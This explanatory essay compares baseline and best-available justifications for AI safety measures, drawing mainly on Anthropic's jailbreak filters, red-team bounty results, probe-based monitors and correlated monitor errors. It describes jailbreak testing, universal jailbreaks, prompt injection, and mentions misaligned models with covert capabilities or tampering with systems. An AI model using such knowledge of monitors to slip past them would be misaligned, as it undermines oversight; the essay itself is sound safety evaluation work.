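# Better than the baseline or best available: how AI safety measures are justified by comparison

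## What does "better than the baseline" mean in a safety argument?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually justify a safety measure with a baseline argument. They pick a baseline, such as the same system without the measure or the way things work today, show that less harm occurs with the measure, and conclude that it is worth adopting. A more demanding test, the best-available comparison, compares the measure with the strongest feasible alternative that would use the same resources. A measure can pass the first test and fail the second because money, computing power and staff time are limited. Using them for one measure has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the developer gives up.

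*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, announces how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested two new filters, one on what goes into a model and one on what comes out. The company generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and ran them with and without the filters. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

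Those figures are good evidence that the filters help, at least against machine-written attacks like these. They don't show whether the model is now safe enough to release, or whether another measure would have done more for the same effort. A 4.4% success rate over 10,000 attacks is still 440 successes, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers contain and how often an attacker can try. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were and each had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker with sixteen tries would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%, and because the test compared the filtered model only with the unfiltered one, it can't show whether another use of that computing would have worked better.

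### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers keep such questions apart by using a safety case, a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they would work for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to whoever decides, perhaps the board or a regulator. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The case has to be about the outcome, so a list of the good practices the developer followed is not enough. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the chance that the system causes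 an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a test result or other artefact that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning by which the evidence supports the claim.

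Much of the trouble with baseline arguments lies in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Anthropic's test on 10,000 synthetic prompts supports the claim "the filter blocks most jailbreaks of these kinds" with very little further argument. To use the same test to support the claim "the filtered model is acceptably safe for public release", someone would have to argue that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, that attackers will not adapt, and that the harm from the 4.4% of attacks that still succeed is small enough to accept. Developers do attempt these longer arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to reach an overall assessment of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. One of these claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

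Lee and colleagues list several types of argument, including the comparative argument, which is meant to show that a system behaves no worse than some comparator on defined safety dimensions. Their example is an AI system whose misclassification rate is no higher than that of humans, at 95% confidence. They distinguish this from the threshold-based argument, which estimates the remaining risk and shows that it falls below a limit. A comparative argument doesn't require a limit, so concluding that the system is "acceptably safe" requires the further premise that the comparator is acceptably safe.

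Comparative arguments often omit the premise that the baseline is itself safe. Lee and colleagues illustrate reasoning from test results with a scenario in which a new language model is judged safe and acceptable because it equals or beats ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. Nothing in the scenario establishes that ChatGPT and Gemini are safe. A companion scenario is somewhat stronger because it compares an updated model with its earlier versions, which have been in safe use for over a year, and the update does at least as well on the same benchmarks. In their review of 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims frequently relied on a baseline with no account of how well its safety had been assured.

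### Better than what?

A "baseline" can be any of several comparators, and a measure can beat one and lose to another. In *MARIA*, a framework for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to declare their baselines and report the difference from each one separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the successors to Anthropic's filters with both the previous generation and a set of alternative designs. The table gives an example of each main comparator.

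| Comparator | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Jailbreaks succeed 86% of the time without a filter and 4.4% with it (Anthropic) | Whether another safeguard would do more |
| Current practice | An AI model takes the place of one of two human reviewers of government tenders (Lee and colleagues) | Whether the old process was any good |
| Previous version | New filters refuse 0.05% of user queries, against 0.38% for the old ones (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
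| Human performance | A system misclassifies no more often than people do (Lee and colleagues) | Whether its mistakes are worse in kind |
| A competitor's model | A new model matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks (Lee and colleagues) | Whether any of the three is safe |
| Best feasible alternative | Several filter designs compete on robustness, refusals and computing cost (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Whether the list of rivals was long enough |
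| Not deploying at all | An organization compares its new system with having no system (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the benefits justify the added risk |

Even a comparison with rivals can be narrow. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had the lowest computing overhead of the designs in the paper, and attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it at the lowest rate, 0.005 per thousand queries. That is a good reason to choose it over the other designs. But they were all filter systems of the same family, so the result can't show whether the effort should have gone into filters at all.

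The choice of baseline also changes how large an improvement looks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind the 2025 announcement, tested attacks sampled from human attempts to break the system. About 16% of them succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against a model with ordinary harmlessness training. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and filters on both input and output cut it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the pair of filters lowered the success rate by about 13.5 percentage points compared with the ordinarily trained model. On the synthetic prompts, the reduction was more than 81 points. For an engineer who already runs the input filter and is deciding whether to add the output filter, the relevant drop is only 1.5 points, from 2% to 0.5%.

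### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose that without a certain AI model the chance of some kind of attack is 100 in a million per year. Releasing the model with no safeguard would raise it to 120, and releasing it with a filter would raise it to 105. (The numbers are invented.) The absolute risk with the filter in place is 105 in a million: the total that remains, with no subtraction for what would have happened anyway. The marginal risk is the difference from a stated baseline, which Chen and colleagues write as

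MR = R(new) − R(baseline).

The filtered model has a marginal risk of −15 in a million relative to the unfiltered model and +5 in a million relative to not releasing the model. Both figures are correct, so the developer can say that the filter reduced risk, and a critic can say that the release increased it. Neither figure shows whether a different safeguard at the same cost would have reduced risk more. If one would have brought the total down to 102 in a million instead of 105, choosing the filter gave up a reduction of another 3 in a million.

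If a regulator limited absolute risk to 50 in a million, every option here would fail, including not releasing the model, because most of the risk comes from sources other than the model. This helps explain why Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think that limits should usually refer to marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. For a danger that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract, so absolute and marginal risk are the same.

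They also warn that an increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms, as a number of deaths or attacks, because a percentage doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. If heart attacks became 5% deadlier, many more people would die than if shark attacks did. The filtered model above raises the risk by 5%, which means one extra attack every two hundred thousand years. If the starting risk had been one in a million a year, the same 5% would have meant one extra attack every twenty million years.

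Which baseline to subtract is often unclear. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should be the world with or without current AI systems, and whether those systems should include the company's own. If a developer always compares a new model with its last one and accepts an extra risk of 5 in a million each time, five releases add 25 in a million, though no single step looks large. Tying the baseline to a fixed date avoids this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, takes a similar approach in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is about whether a model could stand in for rare experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

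### Why differences are easier to measure than totals

The same policy commits Anthropic to analysing, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. These estimates tend to be verbal rather than numerical. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating indicates a higher risk but not how much higher, so no one can compare the increase with the cost of a new safeguard.

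Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why the total is hard to estimate. Past incidents are few, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. Many of the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Chen and colleagues describe a related difficulty in more everyday uses of AI, where evaluators often lack a "ground truth", the correct answer against which to score a system. Sometimes nobody can know it. For example, a court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done on bail. It may emerge only years later, as when a government supplier turns out to be fraudulent. It may also take too much expert time to establish, or an organization may decline to collect it.

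A side-by-side test gets around much of this. As a rough model, let the yearly harm from jailbreaks be

R = A × s × h,

where A is the number of serious attempts, s the share that succeed and h the average harm from a success. Anthropic's test measured s twice, at 86% and 4.4%. If A and h are the same with and without the filter, they cancel when one divides one risk by the other, and the filter leaves about 5% of the original harm. The company can work this out without knowing how many attackers exist or what they would do with the answers.

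This comparison gives only a ratio, however. A 95% cut in a large danger may be the best use of a budget, while the same cut in a negligible one, such as shark attacks, may be a waste. To calculate how much harm a safeguard prevents, the developer still needs A and h. These terms may also fail to cancel, for instance if attackers who meet a filter try harder or move to another model. So the comparison is enough to show a benefit, and may be enough to rank two safeguards against the same threat, but it is a poor guide to dividing a budget between different threats.

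Comparisons without ground truth can be fragile. Lee and colleagues consider replacing one of two human reviewers of government tenders with GPT-4o. Two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with GPT-4o was inconsistent 2.8% of the time. They read this marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points as "slightly better". The trial had 200 synthetic tenders, so if the rates are shares of tenders, the gap is less than half a tender. The firmer result is that 2.8% is below their acceptance limit of 5%, but this tests the total risk rather than the difference, though they use the same symbol for both. Two reviewers can also agree on a bad score, so consistency doesn't show that their scores are correct.

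Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the tender study, examined a similar replacement. They found that throughput improved, but human and AI reviewers generally agreed less than two humans did. The AI also introduced new risks, such as prompt injection, in which text hidden in an application manipulates the model that reads it. A single "difference from baseline" would have to combine all these changes. Chen and colleagues also note that organizations rarely measure the risks of their existing processes, and often accept those risks because nothing has gone badly wrong or because no better alternative exists. In the latter case, someone once judged or assumed that the baseline was the best available option, and that comparison may now be out of date.

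Policies raise the same three questions as filters. A person can favour requiring safety cases because that would be better than the status quo, while leaving open whether another approach would be better still. Industries adopted safety cases as an improvement on the older method of following fixed design rules, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that method. Critics argue that a safety case can give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Even the claim that they are better than the status quo therefore rests largely on professional judgement.

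## When is beating the baseline enough reason to adopt a measure?

The difference between a baseline argument and a best-available comparison is easiest to see in symbols. Let R(x) be the risk that remains under option x, and let the menu be everything the decision-maker could afford to do. A baseline argument for a measure m over a baseline b establishes that

R(m) < R(b).

To conclude that m leaves the least risk, one needs

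R(m) ≤ R(x) for every x on the menu.

A measure m that beats the baseline b is guaranteed to be the best available option only if m and b are the only options. If there is a third option c, the conclusion also depends on c being no better than m, which a test of m against b cannot show.

Dominating the baseline doesn't show that a measure is the best available either. In the framework of Chen and colleagues, one system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and strictly better on at least one. For example, a developer's current filter might leave a risk of 10 in 1,000 and wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests. Retraining it would reduce the risk to 8 in 1,000 and leave wrongful refusals at 2%, while a different design would reduce the risk to 5 in 1,000 and wrongful refusals to 1%. The retrained filter dominates the current one, and the different design dominates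 both. If the developer tests and adopts only the retrained filter, it can truthfully report an improvement with no drawback, even though the other design would have been better on both dimensions.

Most measures don't dominate doing nothing, because they use resources. Chen and colleagues would call the two options incomparable until further tests or assumptions settle which is better. One way to settle this is to ask what else the same resources could achieve.

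### Three measures and one budget

Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 10 in 1,000 a year and the developer has 10 units to spend. Measure A costs 10 units and removes 40% of the risk. B costs 6 and removes 35%, and C costs 4 and removes 30%.

| Plan | Cost | Risk left (in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| C alone | 4 | 7 |
| B alone | 6 | 6.5 |
| A alone | 10 | 6 |
| B and C, working independently | 10 | 4.55 |
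| B and C, stopping the same failures | 10 | 6.5 |

All three measures beat the baseline, and A beats it by the most, but B and C together cost the same as A. If B and C work independently, C stops 30% of the failures that get past B, which leaves 10 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 4.55 failures in 1,000. That is 1.45 fewer than A leaves for the same money. If C stops only failures that B would have stopped anyway, the pair leaves 6.5 in 1,000, which is 0.5 more than A leaves.

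A is better than B and C together only if B also stops more than five-sixths of the incidents that C stops. On its own, B stops 3.5 incidents in 1,000 and C stops 3. If v of those are the same incidents, the pair stops 6.5 − v and leaves 3.5 + v. A leaves 6, so the pair is better as long as v is below 2.5. If B and C work independently, v is 1.05, well below that threshold.

So the developer needs only a rough idea of the overlap, which it can get by running both measures on the same attacks, as researchers have done with real monitors. Testing B and C separately against the baseline won't show the overlap, since those tests give 35% and 30% whatever the overlap is. Ranking the measures by value for money doesn't determine which to buy either. C removes the most risk per unit spent, but a developer who buys only C leaves 6 units unspent and still faces a risk of 7 in 1,000.

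### When the weaker comparison is enough

A developer can sometimes adopt a measure m before working out the rest of the best plan, where a plan is any affordable set of measures. This is possible if adding m to any plan that lacks it produces another affordable plan with less risk. Every best plan then contains m, because any plan without it could be improved.

Beating the baseline is most clearly enough reason to adopt a measure when the measure uses only spare resources. Say a company has paid for computing time that expires at the end of the month, and nobody has another use for it. Running extra automated attacks on its own model overnight then uses no computing time that the company needs elsewhere. Staff time is much less often spare. If an engineer has to spend Monday reading the results of the attacks, that time can't go to other work. Tinghög (2021), in *Alternativkostnadens psykologi*,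 a Swedish report on the psychology of opportunity cost, cites an estimate that public administration requires about eleven billion hours of paperwork from Americans each year. He suspects that people rarely consider the opportunity cost of a new administrative routine.

The measure must also not block a better one. Keeping records of what an AI agent does leaves the developer free to add almost any monitor later, and the monitor will probably need the records. An exclusive five-year contract with one monitoring supplier, even at a low price, stops the developer from switching to a better supplier during that time. A weak law can also block a stronger one if legislators then regard the subject as closed.

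The measure must also still help when combined with the safeguards already in place. A limit on requests per account reduces the number of attacks, while a filter reduces the share that succeed, so each remains useful alongside the other. A second filter may stop few additional attacks once the first is running, as with Anthropic's output filter. The second filter still helps, but there is less benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

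People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and a developer with a new monitor may let its agents act with fewer human approvals. If a measure removes a share r of the risk per task, and the number of equally risky tasks then grows by a factor g, the total risk is (1 − r) × g times what it was. It stays below the baseline only if

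g < 1 / (1 − r).

For measure A, which removes 40% of the risk, the limit is about 1.67, so two-thirds more tasks would cancel the benefit. For a filter that removes 95%, use would have to grow twentyfold. A trial that holds use constant measures r but not g. The problem doesn't arise if behaviour can't respond to the measure, as with a background check on an agent whose workload and permissions are fixed. The extra use may be worth a great deal, but the developer has then given up some of the safety gain for usefulness, and the claim that the measure lowered the total risk may no longer be true.

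Reversibility matters because the developer may be wrong about any of this. Suppose all three measures are services it can buy and cancel monthly. It can buy A at once, spend a month finding out how much B and C overlap, and then switch if it needs to. The risk during that month is about 0.33 in 1,000 lower than with no measure. If A were instead a machine with no resale value, buying it would use up the year's budget. If B and C then turned out to be independent, the developer would face an extra risk of 1.45 in 1,000 for the year.

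### Good parts in an imperfect system

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that improvements can fail to combine. Their general theory of the second best rejects the idea that an economy that can't meet all the conditions for perfect efficiency should meet as many as it can.

The political philosopher David Wiens sets out the mathematics in a form that doesn't depend on economics. In the notation of Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, the aim is to make some function F of several variables as large as possible within a limit G on what is jointly achievable. At the ideal point, every variable i satisfies

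Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ,

where Fᵢ is the value of a little more of i, Gᵢ is what a little more of it costs, and n is a reference variable. The rate at which one would be willing to trade two things equals the rate at which one can. Now suppose that some obstacle holds one of these pairs out of balance. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best point still available will, in general, break the equations for the other pairs too, even though it would be possible to satisfy them.

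Lipsey's *Generality versus Context Specificity* gives a numerical example of an economy with three goods, where nobody can remove a 10% tax on the second. The best tax on the third good is 4.8%, whereas it would be zero in an undistorted economy. With only the second good taxed, people buy too much of the third in its place, and a small tax on the third partly corrects this. Abolishing an existing tax on the third good would make people worse off unless that tax were above about 9.8%.

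Safety engineers can meet a similar problem. Suppose reviewers can read 100 alerts a day. One monitor raises 100 alerts, which include 8 of the day's 10 attacks, and the reviewers catch all 8. A more sensitive monitor flags all 10 attacks but raises 400 alerts. If the reviewers read a random quarter of them, they catch 2.5 attacks on average. The second monitor would be better if there were enough reviewers to read every alert, or if it ranked its alerts well, but it is worse under current conditions.

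Piecemeal improvement is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the inference from "this is how the part would look in an ideal system" to "this change will improve the system we have". A developer who tests a measure inside the real system, with the other safeguards running and the usual number of reviewers, doesn't rely on that inference. The theorem also has exceptions. If the variables are separable, which roughly means that the value of changing one doesn't depend on the level of the others, the ideal conditions for the unaffected parts still hold. Wiens thinks separability would be surprising in a real economy with thousands of products. It may be less rare among a handful of safeguards, but someone would have to check.

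Wiens also shows that many obstacles don't produce the theorem's surprising results. He imagines a society whose value is the product of its freedom, equality and security, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under his assumptions about the trade-offs, the ideal has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best response is to leave freedom where it was and raise security to about 0.96. The rule for balancing freedom against security doesn't change. A simple ceiling like this calls for the sort of adjustment one would expect, and so does an obstacle that makes one good harder to achieve. The cap on reviewers' time is also a simple ceiling, and anyone who knows about it can see why the quieter monitor is better. The surprising results arise when the obstacle fixes the balance between two things, as the tax does with prices.

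Economists still disagree about what to do when the effects of a change are unknown. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a policymaker who can't tell which way to move should follow the ideal rule, because losses grow faster the further policy is from the best setting. A blind step away from the ideal rule therefore loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey replies that real policymakers don't start from the ideal. By Ng's own reasoning, a blind step from any starting point has a negative expected value, which supports leaving things as they are. Lipsey also doubts that losses keep growing in this way, because then a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. In a later answer, *Theory of Third Best*, Ng accepts the general second-best result but maintains that useful piecemeal policies may exist.

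Safety decisions are rarely that uninformed, since a developer usually has some evidence about whether a measure will raise or lower the risk. Lipsey's positive advice is more useful here. He thinks piecemeal analysis works well when the goal is narrow and the context is known, as when choosing the cheapest scheme for reaching a given pollution level. Comparing safeguards against one specified threat, in one system and on one budget, meets those conditions, but whether a measure makes AI safer in general is much harder to answer piecemeal.

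### Why people overlook the alternatives

People may overlook alternatives unless prompted to consider them. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students to imagine that a DVD they had long wanted was on sale for $14.99. Half could choose to buy it or not buy it. For the other half, the second option was "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The two versions mean the same thing, but the share willing to buy fell from 75% to 55% with the second wording.

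The effect also appeared when people chose between two products. In an online study, 196 participants could choose a $399 iPod, a $299 one, or neither. Roughly half wanted neither. Among the rest, adding the words "leaving you $100 in cash" to the cheaper model raised its share from 37% to 73%. When 88 students chose between real mugs with $10 they had just earned, a similar reminder raised the cheaper mug's share from 40% to 60%, though with so few people the result was only borderline statistically significant.

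In the experiment most relevant to people who review safety proposals, Frederick and colleagues asked 235 students to choose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 stereo, and made some of them think harder by first listing every advantage and disadvantage of each. Some students were also reminded that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 in cash. The reminder raised that stereo's share from 70% to 86% among those who made lists, and from 66% to 87% among those who simply chose. Among the list-makers, only 13% of those who weren't reminded mentioned anything else the money could buy, compared with 30% of those who were. People can therefore list pros and cons carefully and still miss the alternatives altogether, because they list the features of the options in front of them.

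Frederick and colleagues tested whether the reminder worked only by hinting that the experimenters approved of thrift. In what looked like an unrelated study, some students listed things they would like to buy for about $20 before they chose between two phones that differed in price by $20. The share choosing the cheaper phone rose from 30% to 47%, although the question itself contained no hint.

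Later experiments found the same tendency, but weaker. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments with 14,005 observations. The average effect was 0.22 on Cohen's d, a standard scale on which 0.2 counts as small. The original studies had found effects of 0.45 to 0.85, and without them the average fell to 0.16. With an effect of that size, if half of people would turn a product down without a reminder, about 57% would do so with one. The pooled results also showed signs that studies with weak or contrary findings had gone unpublished, but these signs disappeared when Maguire and colleagues removed the 2009 experiments. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical, and none concerned AI safety.

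Frederick and colleagues expected people on tight budgets to be more alert to what they were giving up. Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues found no support for this in five large experiments, reported in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*. If the result carries over from households to organizations, a small safety team may be no better than a rich one at noticing alternatives.

Public spending is closer to the decisions that developers and regulators make. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, recruited 809 members of the Swedish public and 148 international experts on setting priorities in health care. Each person considered four health proposals and four private purchases. In one scenario, the participant was a health official who could fund a life-saving cancer screening programme for 48 million kronor a year. Half the participants,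 chosen at random, saw a "No" option with a note that the money would go to other health measures.

Tinghög reports that the reminder lowered the share of the public who chose to invest from 80% to 74%, and the share of experts from 62% to 51%. The experts were more sceptical to begin with, but the reminder still affected them despite their training. It had no significant effect overall on private purchases, which surprised Persson and Tinghög. A further analysis found the usual pattern among younger participants and the reverse among older ones, but it was unplanned and so is weaker evidence than the main result. Results from other policy experiments are mixed. Maguire and colleagues describe one on health-care rationing that found no effect and one on criminal punishment that found quite a large one.

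People may neglect opportunity costs even more when safety is at stake. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) studied people who had said they were indifferent between two treatments, one with a lower health risk and the other with a lower cost. When they had to choose, the public picked the lower health risk 92% of the time and the experts 84%. People seem to give extra weight to whichever feature is easiest to defend, even after they have said that the saving makes up for the higher risk. In *The psychology of opportunity costs*, an English summary of his report, Tinghög uses patient safety as his main example, writing that it often takes priority over everything else and that decision-makers rarely discuss openly what else the resources could do.

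The people who declined after a reminder did not necessarily choose better. The screening programme may have been the best use of the money, and a reminder that only makes reviewers reject proposals could leave a system with fewer safeguards. A reminder's effect also depends on how good the alternative seems. Frederick and colleagues found that mentioning the $300 saving had much less effect when they added an unattractive example of how to spend it, a weekend trip to Des Moines, Iowa. Similarly, a safety proposal that names one weak alternative could prompt less thought about other options than one that only states how much money is at stake.

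## Does adding a monitor beat the other ways to spend the same effort?

In 2025, Anthropic published evidence for its filters that mostly compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. About a year later, in January 2026, it published a comparison of four filter designs on failures, compute use and refusals.

The 2025 filters cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is uncertain because the increase amounts to 19 conversations in Anthropic's random sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

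*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also compared its trained filters with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an untrained filter, using written instructions alone, step-by-step reasoning, or 32 worked examples. The trained filters stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. These results support the trained filters better than the comparison with no filter does, although they were cheaper partly because they were built on a smaller model.

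The most impressive human testing was of a different system, a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. But the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a filtered model, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

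### Four designs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* starts from the 2025 design, which has separate input and output filters. The output filter checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Neither filter receives the whole conversation, and some replies are recognizably harmful only when read with the request that produced them.

An exchange filter closes that gap. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new piece of the reply together with the prompt. It takes 50% more compute than the separate filters because it checks replies with a larger model than the small one Anthropic had been using.

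A cascade further reduces the compute needed. A small filter reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small filter can raise many false alarms because passing an exchange on doesn't refuse it. Out of a million exchanges, it escalates about 100,000, and the system refuses about 360.

The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange filter, but only part of that saving comes from the two-stage arrangement. Anthropic had also rebuilt the larger filter on a newer model with more efficient software, which alone cut its compute by a factor of three. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

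The small filter still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, because it read everything. The final design replaces it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b),

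where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system averages the probe's recent scores, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the larger filter checks it too. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the filter's at 45%.

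Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each design. It counted a serious failure when a jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the counts and assume that failures occur independently.

| Design | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts (95% range) | Cost (separate filters = 100) | Refusals per million exchanges |
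|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange filter | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 150 | 380 |
| Cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 27.8 | 360 |
| Probe and filter | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 500 |

If the separate filters add 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the final system adds about 0.8%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account, gives a similar figure of roughly 1%.

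The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 3,800 refusals per million exchanges to 500. But the 3,800 comes from the small 2025 sample, with filters that covered only chemical weapons, and the 500 from a month of live traffic. Anthropic rebuilt the old design for the 2026 comparison, and the rebuilt version refused 730 exchanges per million. Compared with that rate, the final system cut refusals by about a third, and it refused more exchanges than either the exchange filter or the cascade.

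An average over all traffic can also hide a higher refusal rate for some users. The 2025 filters raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than elsewhere. If 1% of exchanges were about chemistry or biology and all 500 refusals fell on them, the system would refuse one in twenty of those exchanges. The problem has continued with newer models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

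If we take the table at face value, the cascade dominates both the separate filters and the exchange filter. The final system uses an eighth as much computing as the cascade but refuses 140 more exchanges per million, so it doesn't dominate the cascade. A developer with plenty of computing and many scientists among its users could reasonably prefer the cascade.

### How much can two failures show?

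Anthropic reports that the exchange filter had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the separate filters, but the exchange filter's rate is based on only two failures. At the separate filters' rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of attempts. If the designs were equally hard to break, and the 15 failures fell at random across all 921,000 attempts, the exchange filter would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. The counts are compatible with its true failure rate being anywhere from a twentieth to twice that of the separate filters. To detect a real halving reliably, Anthropic would have needed more than two million attempts on each design.

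The final system's single failure has the same problem. If the system were only as hard to break as the separate filters, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. If it were only as hard to break as the cascade, it would do so about half the time, so there is no real evidence that it improves on the cascade.

There is better evidence for judging the reply in the context of the prompt, which all three newer designs do. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. If nothing had improved, a gap that large would appear between 4% and 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence at best. The newer designs also differ from the old one in other ways, and one skilled tester can find several related failures, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

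The conditions also changed between rounds. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange filter and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think the change of model matters little, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the filters. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked on every question than for narrower ones.

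Some of these changes probably made the newer systems easier to break, since the testers were better informed and could earn more. Others could have lowered the count of failures even if the filters had stayed the same. A jailbreak that answers six of the eight questions is a serious failure, but a tester who would earn little for it has less reason to submit it. Sending queries also no longer used up testers' credits. If testers responded by sending more queries for each idea, failures per query would fall even against an identical filter.

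The systems rank differently by time to find a failure than by failures per query. Testers estimated that the cascade's serious failures took an average of 33 hours each to find, less than the exchange filter's. The final system's only failure took an estimated 30 hours. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's count therefore leaves out some failures that a determined attacker could find.

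The cost figures are much more reliable because they don't depend on rare events. A developer choosing among these four designs can be fairly confident that the final system is far cheaper, and has no good reason to think it is less safe. That is enough to justify choosing it over the separate filters, though the failure counts can't support calling it "the most robust design".

### What a second monitor adds

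The final system uses two monitors on suspicious exchanges. A second monitor is valuable for what it catches among the cases that the first one misses. Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the existing monitor misses, m₂ the share that the new one misses, and J the share that both miss. The new monitor then catches a fraction

1 − J / m₁

of the attacks that get past the existing one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that ties J to the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

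J = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

They apply it to two AI judges that accept the same false claim, but the algebra is the same for two monitors that let the same attack through. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains, as in the more favourable version of the earlier budget example.

Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attacks. Its existing monitor misses 50 of them, and a new one, tested alone, misses 100.

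| Correlation between errors | Attacks that both miss | Attacks that only the new monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.28 | 23 | 27 |
| 0.56 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.69 (the maximum possible here) | 50 | 0 |

The new monitor stops 90% of attacks in every row, so a test against no monitor would give the same favorable result each time. But the number of extra attacks it stops for this developer ranges from 45 to none.

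Adding a monitor can also increase false alarms. If either monitor can block an exchange, and each alone would block 500 harmless exchanges per million, the pair may block up to 1,000. To get back to 500, the developer has to make both less strict, and both then miss more attacks. A fair test compares the pair with the best single monitor the same money would buy, at the same false alarm rate.

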